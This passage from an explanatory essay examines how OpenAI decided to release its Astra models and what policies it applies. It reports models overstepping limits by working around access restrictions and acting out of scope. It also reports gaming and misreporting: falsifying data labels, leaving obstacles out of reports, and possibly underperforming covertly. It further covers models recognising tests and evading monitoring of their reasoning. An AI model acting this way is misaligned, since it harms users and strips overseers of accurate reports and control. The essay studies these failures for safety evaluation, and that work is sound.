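| The same, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Tries to get around an AI reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Severe flags in replayed coding tasks by OpenAI staff | 0.135% | 0.063% |

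The confirmation policy more than halved Sol's rate but made little difference to Astra's. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy (4.5%) than without it (4.3%). A company that had measured this safeguard on Sol, the older model, would have expected it to help much more with Astra than it did.

The last row comes from 54,218 replayed tasks, in which Astra received 34 severe flags and Sol received 73. A severe flag means the monitor found behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce about 630 severe flags. OpenAI calls the prevalence very low but warns that results from its own staff's work do not directly measure safety among customers.

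OpenAI's alignment results don't include a maximum failure rate for releasing Astra, so readers can't tell whether the company would have released it at 5%. OpenAI instead justified the release by comparing Astra with the previous model, Sol. OpenAI's monitors had become less able to detect misbehaviour from Astra's written reasoning, but the company was "confident in still deploying this model to the wider public" because Astra respected restrictions more than Sol did.

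This argument is reasonable only if the tests are equally informative for each model. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI found that Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol in the tasks where neither model showed this awareness. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, although this comparison can't detect awareness that a model doesn't state.

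Apollo Research, which tested Astra before release, was more cautious. In its simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. But in Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra showed awareness of being tested in about half of the samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly in a test, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

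OpenAI also knew about the UK institute's simulated attacks when it released Astra. It reported that the model had acted outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly forbade it. Under a rule allowing no failures of this kind, either result alone would have stopped the release. OpenAI instead relied on further safeguards, including monitoring all tool use by customers' copies of Astra.

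Anthropic has also published a non-zero failure rate alongside a release, under 0.01% of monitored completions for Claude Mythos 5.1. This rate describes past behaviour and does not by itself set a limit for future models.

### One Astra held back, the next released

In late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to the user, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

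The same model had become less "lazy", meaning it was less likely to give up before finishing a task. Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope. An agent trained to push through obstacles will sometimes push through one that somebody put there on purpose. OpenAI evidently decided that the improvement in persistence didn't make up for the decline in the other two areas.

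The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes delay a product because of test results, but the press accounts give no failure rates or pass mark from which to work out its threshold. According to Asianet Newsable's summary, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was worse than earlier versions, which suggests that OpenAI again compared it with its predecessors.

Jain also distinguished internal use from release to customers, for which OpenAI has "an extremely high bar". ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that most of the recent rogue-agent incidents happened during internal evaluations, and that OpenAI didn't say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. A threshold that applies only at release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

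Nearly two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes the system card's finding that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. OpenAI adjusted the model's refusals after finding that its resistance to jailbreaks had declined.

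Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra would also have failed under a strict rule that a new model may be no worse than the last released one on any measure. The explanation may be innocent, since the decline may have been much smaller than GPT-6.1's, or OpenAI may have weighed it against results on other measures. But without GPT-6.1's rates or a limit published beforehand, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 improved enough to meet the old standard or OpenAI accepted a lower one.

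The blogger thezvi takes a harsher view. He thinks merely similar scores mean that OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading, and the challenge harder, as models become more capable. His view is plausible if models behave better when they recognise a test, but the evidence that they do is mixed.

### Safety cases and staged reviews

In its account of its procedures from November 2026, OpenAI puts less weight on any single test result. The company now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear plants, and extended the requirement to offshore oil platforms after the 1988 Piper Alpha disaster.

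A safety case starts with a specific claim and breaks it into smaller ones that somebody can check. For the office agent, the main claim might be that it will cause at most one harmful wrong payment a year at a firm that gives it a million tasks a year. That would depend on four others: that at most one task in 1,000 is hazardous, that the agent fails in at most 2% of those, that the safeguards stop at least 95% of the failures, and that the software allows payments only to approved accounts. The first three give 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 × 0.05, or at most one harmful payment a year. The fourth provides a margin in case one of the first three is wrong.

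Unlike a single pass mark, a safety case lets a reviewer see which claim is weakest and ask for better evidence. But people may write the case to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006, a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had been largely a paperwork exercise, written by people who assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

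OpenAI requires a safety review before each new stage and relies on different protections as a model advances. During research, when it knows least about a model's behaviour, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring, and trains frontier models without live internet access. Once staff can use a model with Slack, company code and a wider range of websites, OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour. OpenAI can also stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to do so, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

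*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a case that supports releasing models in stages. During limited use by staff, a model built for long tasks failed in new ways that the existing tests had missed, and even a stricter pass mark on those tests would not have caught these failures. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

The published account gives no number for any stage and still leaves most of the judgement to OpenAI. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are "sufficient", and its Safety Advisory Group may review the result. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was similarly unspecific in September when he said that the company had to be willing to hold back "when our confidence in safety is not sufficient", as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful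 AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

Outside assessors may make the arguments easier to check. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Apollo, whose team of six will work inside the company for four months. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions
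- strong tests do not bring out such subversion
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The last claim supports the two before it, because if a model can subvert its developers without revealing this in its reasoning, testers may see no sign of it in tests or internal use. But OpenAI's own results call the last claim into question. When asked to alter its visible reasoning, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9% of cases for reasoning of moderate length, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

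Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can redact confidential information from them, but it can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the programme, but argues that it falls short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Unlike an aviation authority, these assessors also can't refuse a certificate.

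### Departing staff and OpenAI's replies

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches before he resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay that thezvi quotes, he argues that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. As far as he knows, none of his colleagues at OpenAI had experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

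Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct", and that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents. The two sides therefore agree on a good deal, but they would probably disagree more about whether OpenAI should have released particular models in the meantime.

Engineering practice from other industries would help most with failures those industries already understand, such as a test environment left connected to the internet. It would help less with a model that exceeds its authority. Robinson himself describes alignment as a scientific problem, because nobody yet knows how to solve it. thezvi thinks even the culture Robinson wants would be inadequate for much more capable systems.

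Another dispute concerns iterative deployment, the practice of releasing models early and learning from how people use them. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, regrets helping spread the idea. He accepts that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but objects to releasing products with known flaws when doing so only gets them out sooner. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that the practice had been "a massive success", and that if further scaling proves too dangerous, the industry will have learned this from iterative deployment.

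Their positions are compatible for failures that nobody has found yet. The new failures in OpenAI's long-running model appeared only once people used it, and a small release of the office agent would show how often customers receive fraudulent invoices. But the company already knows that the agent deletes the only copy of the contracts, so releasing it unrepaired would teach the company little more, and a customer would lose their contracts.
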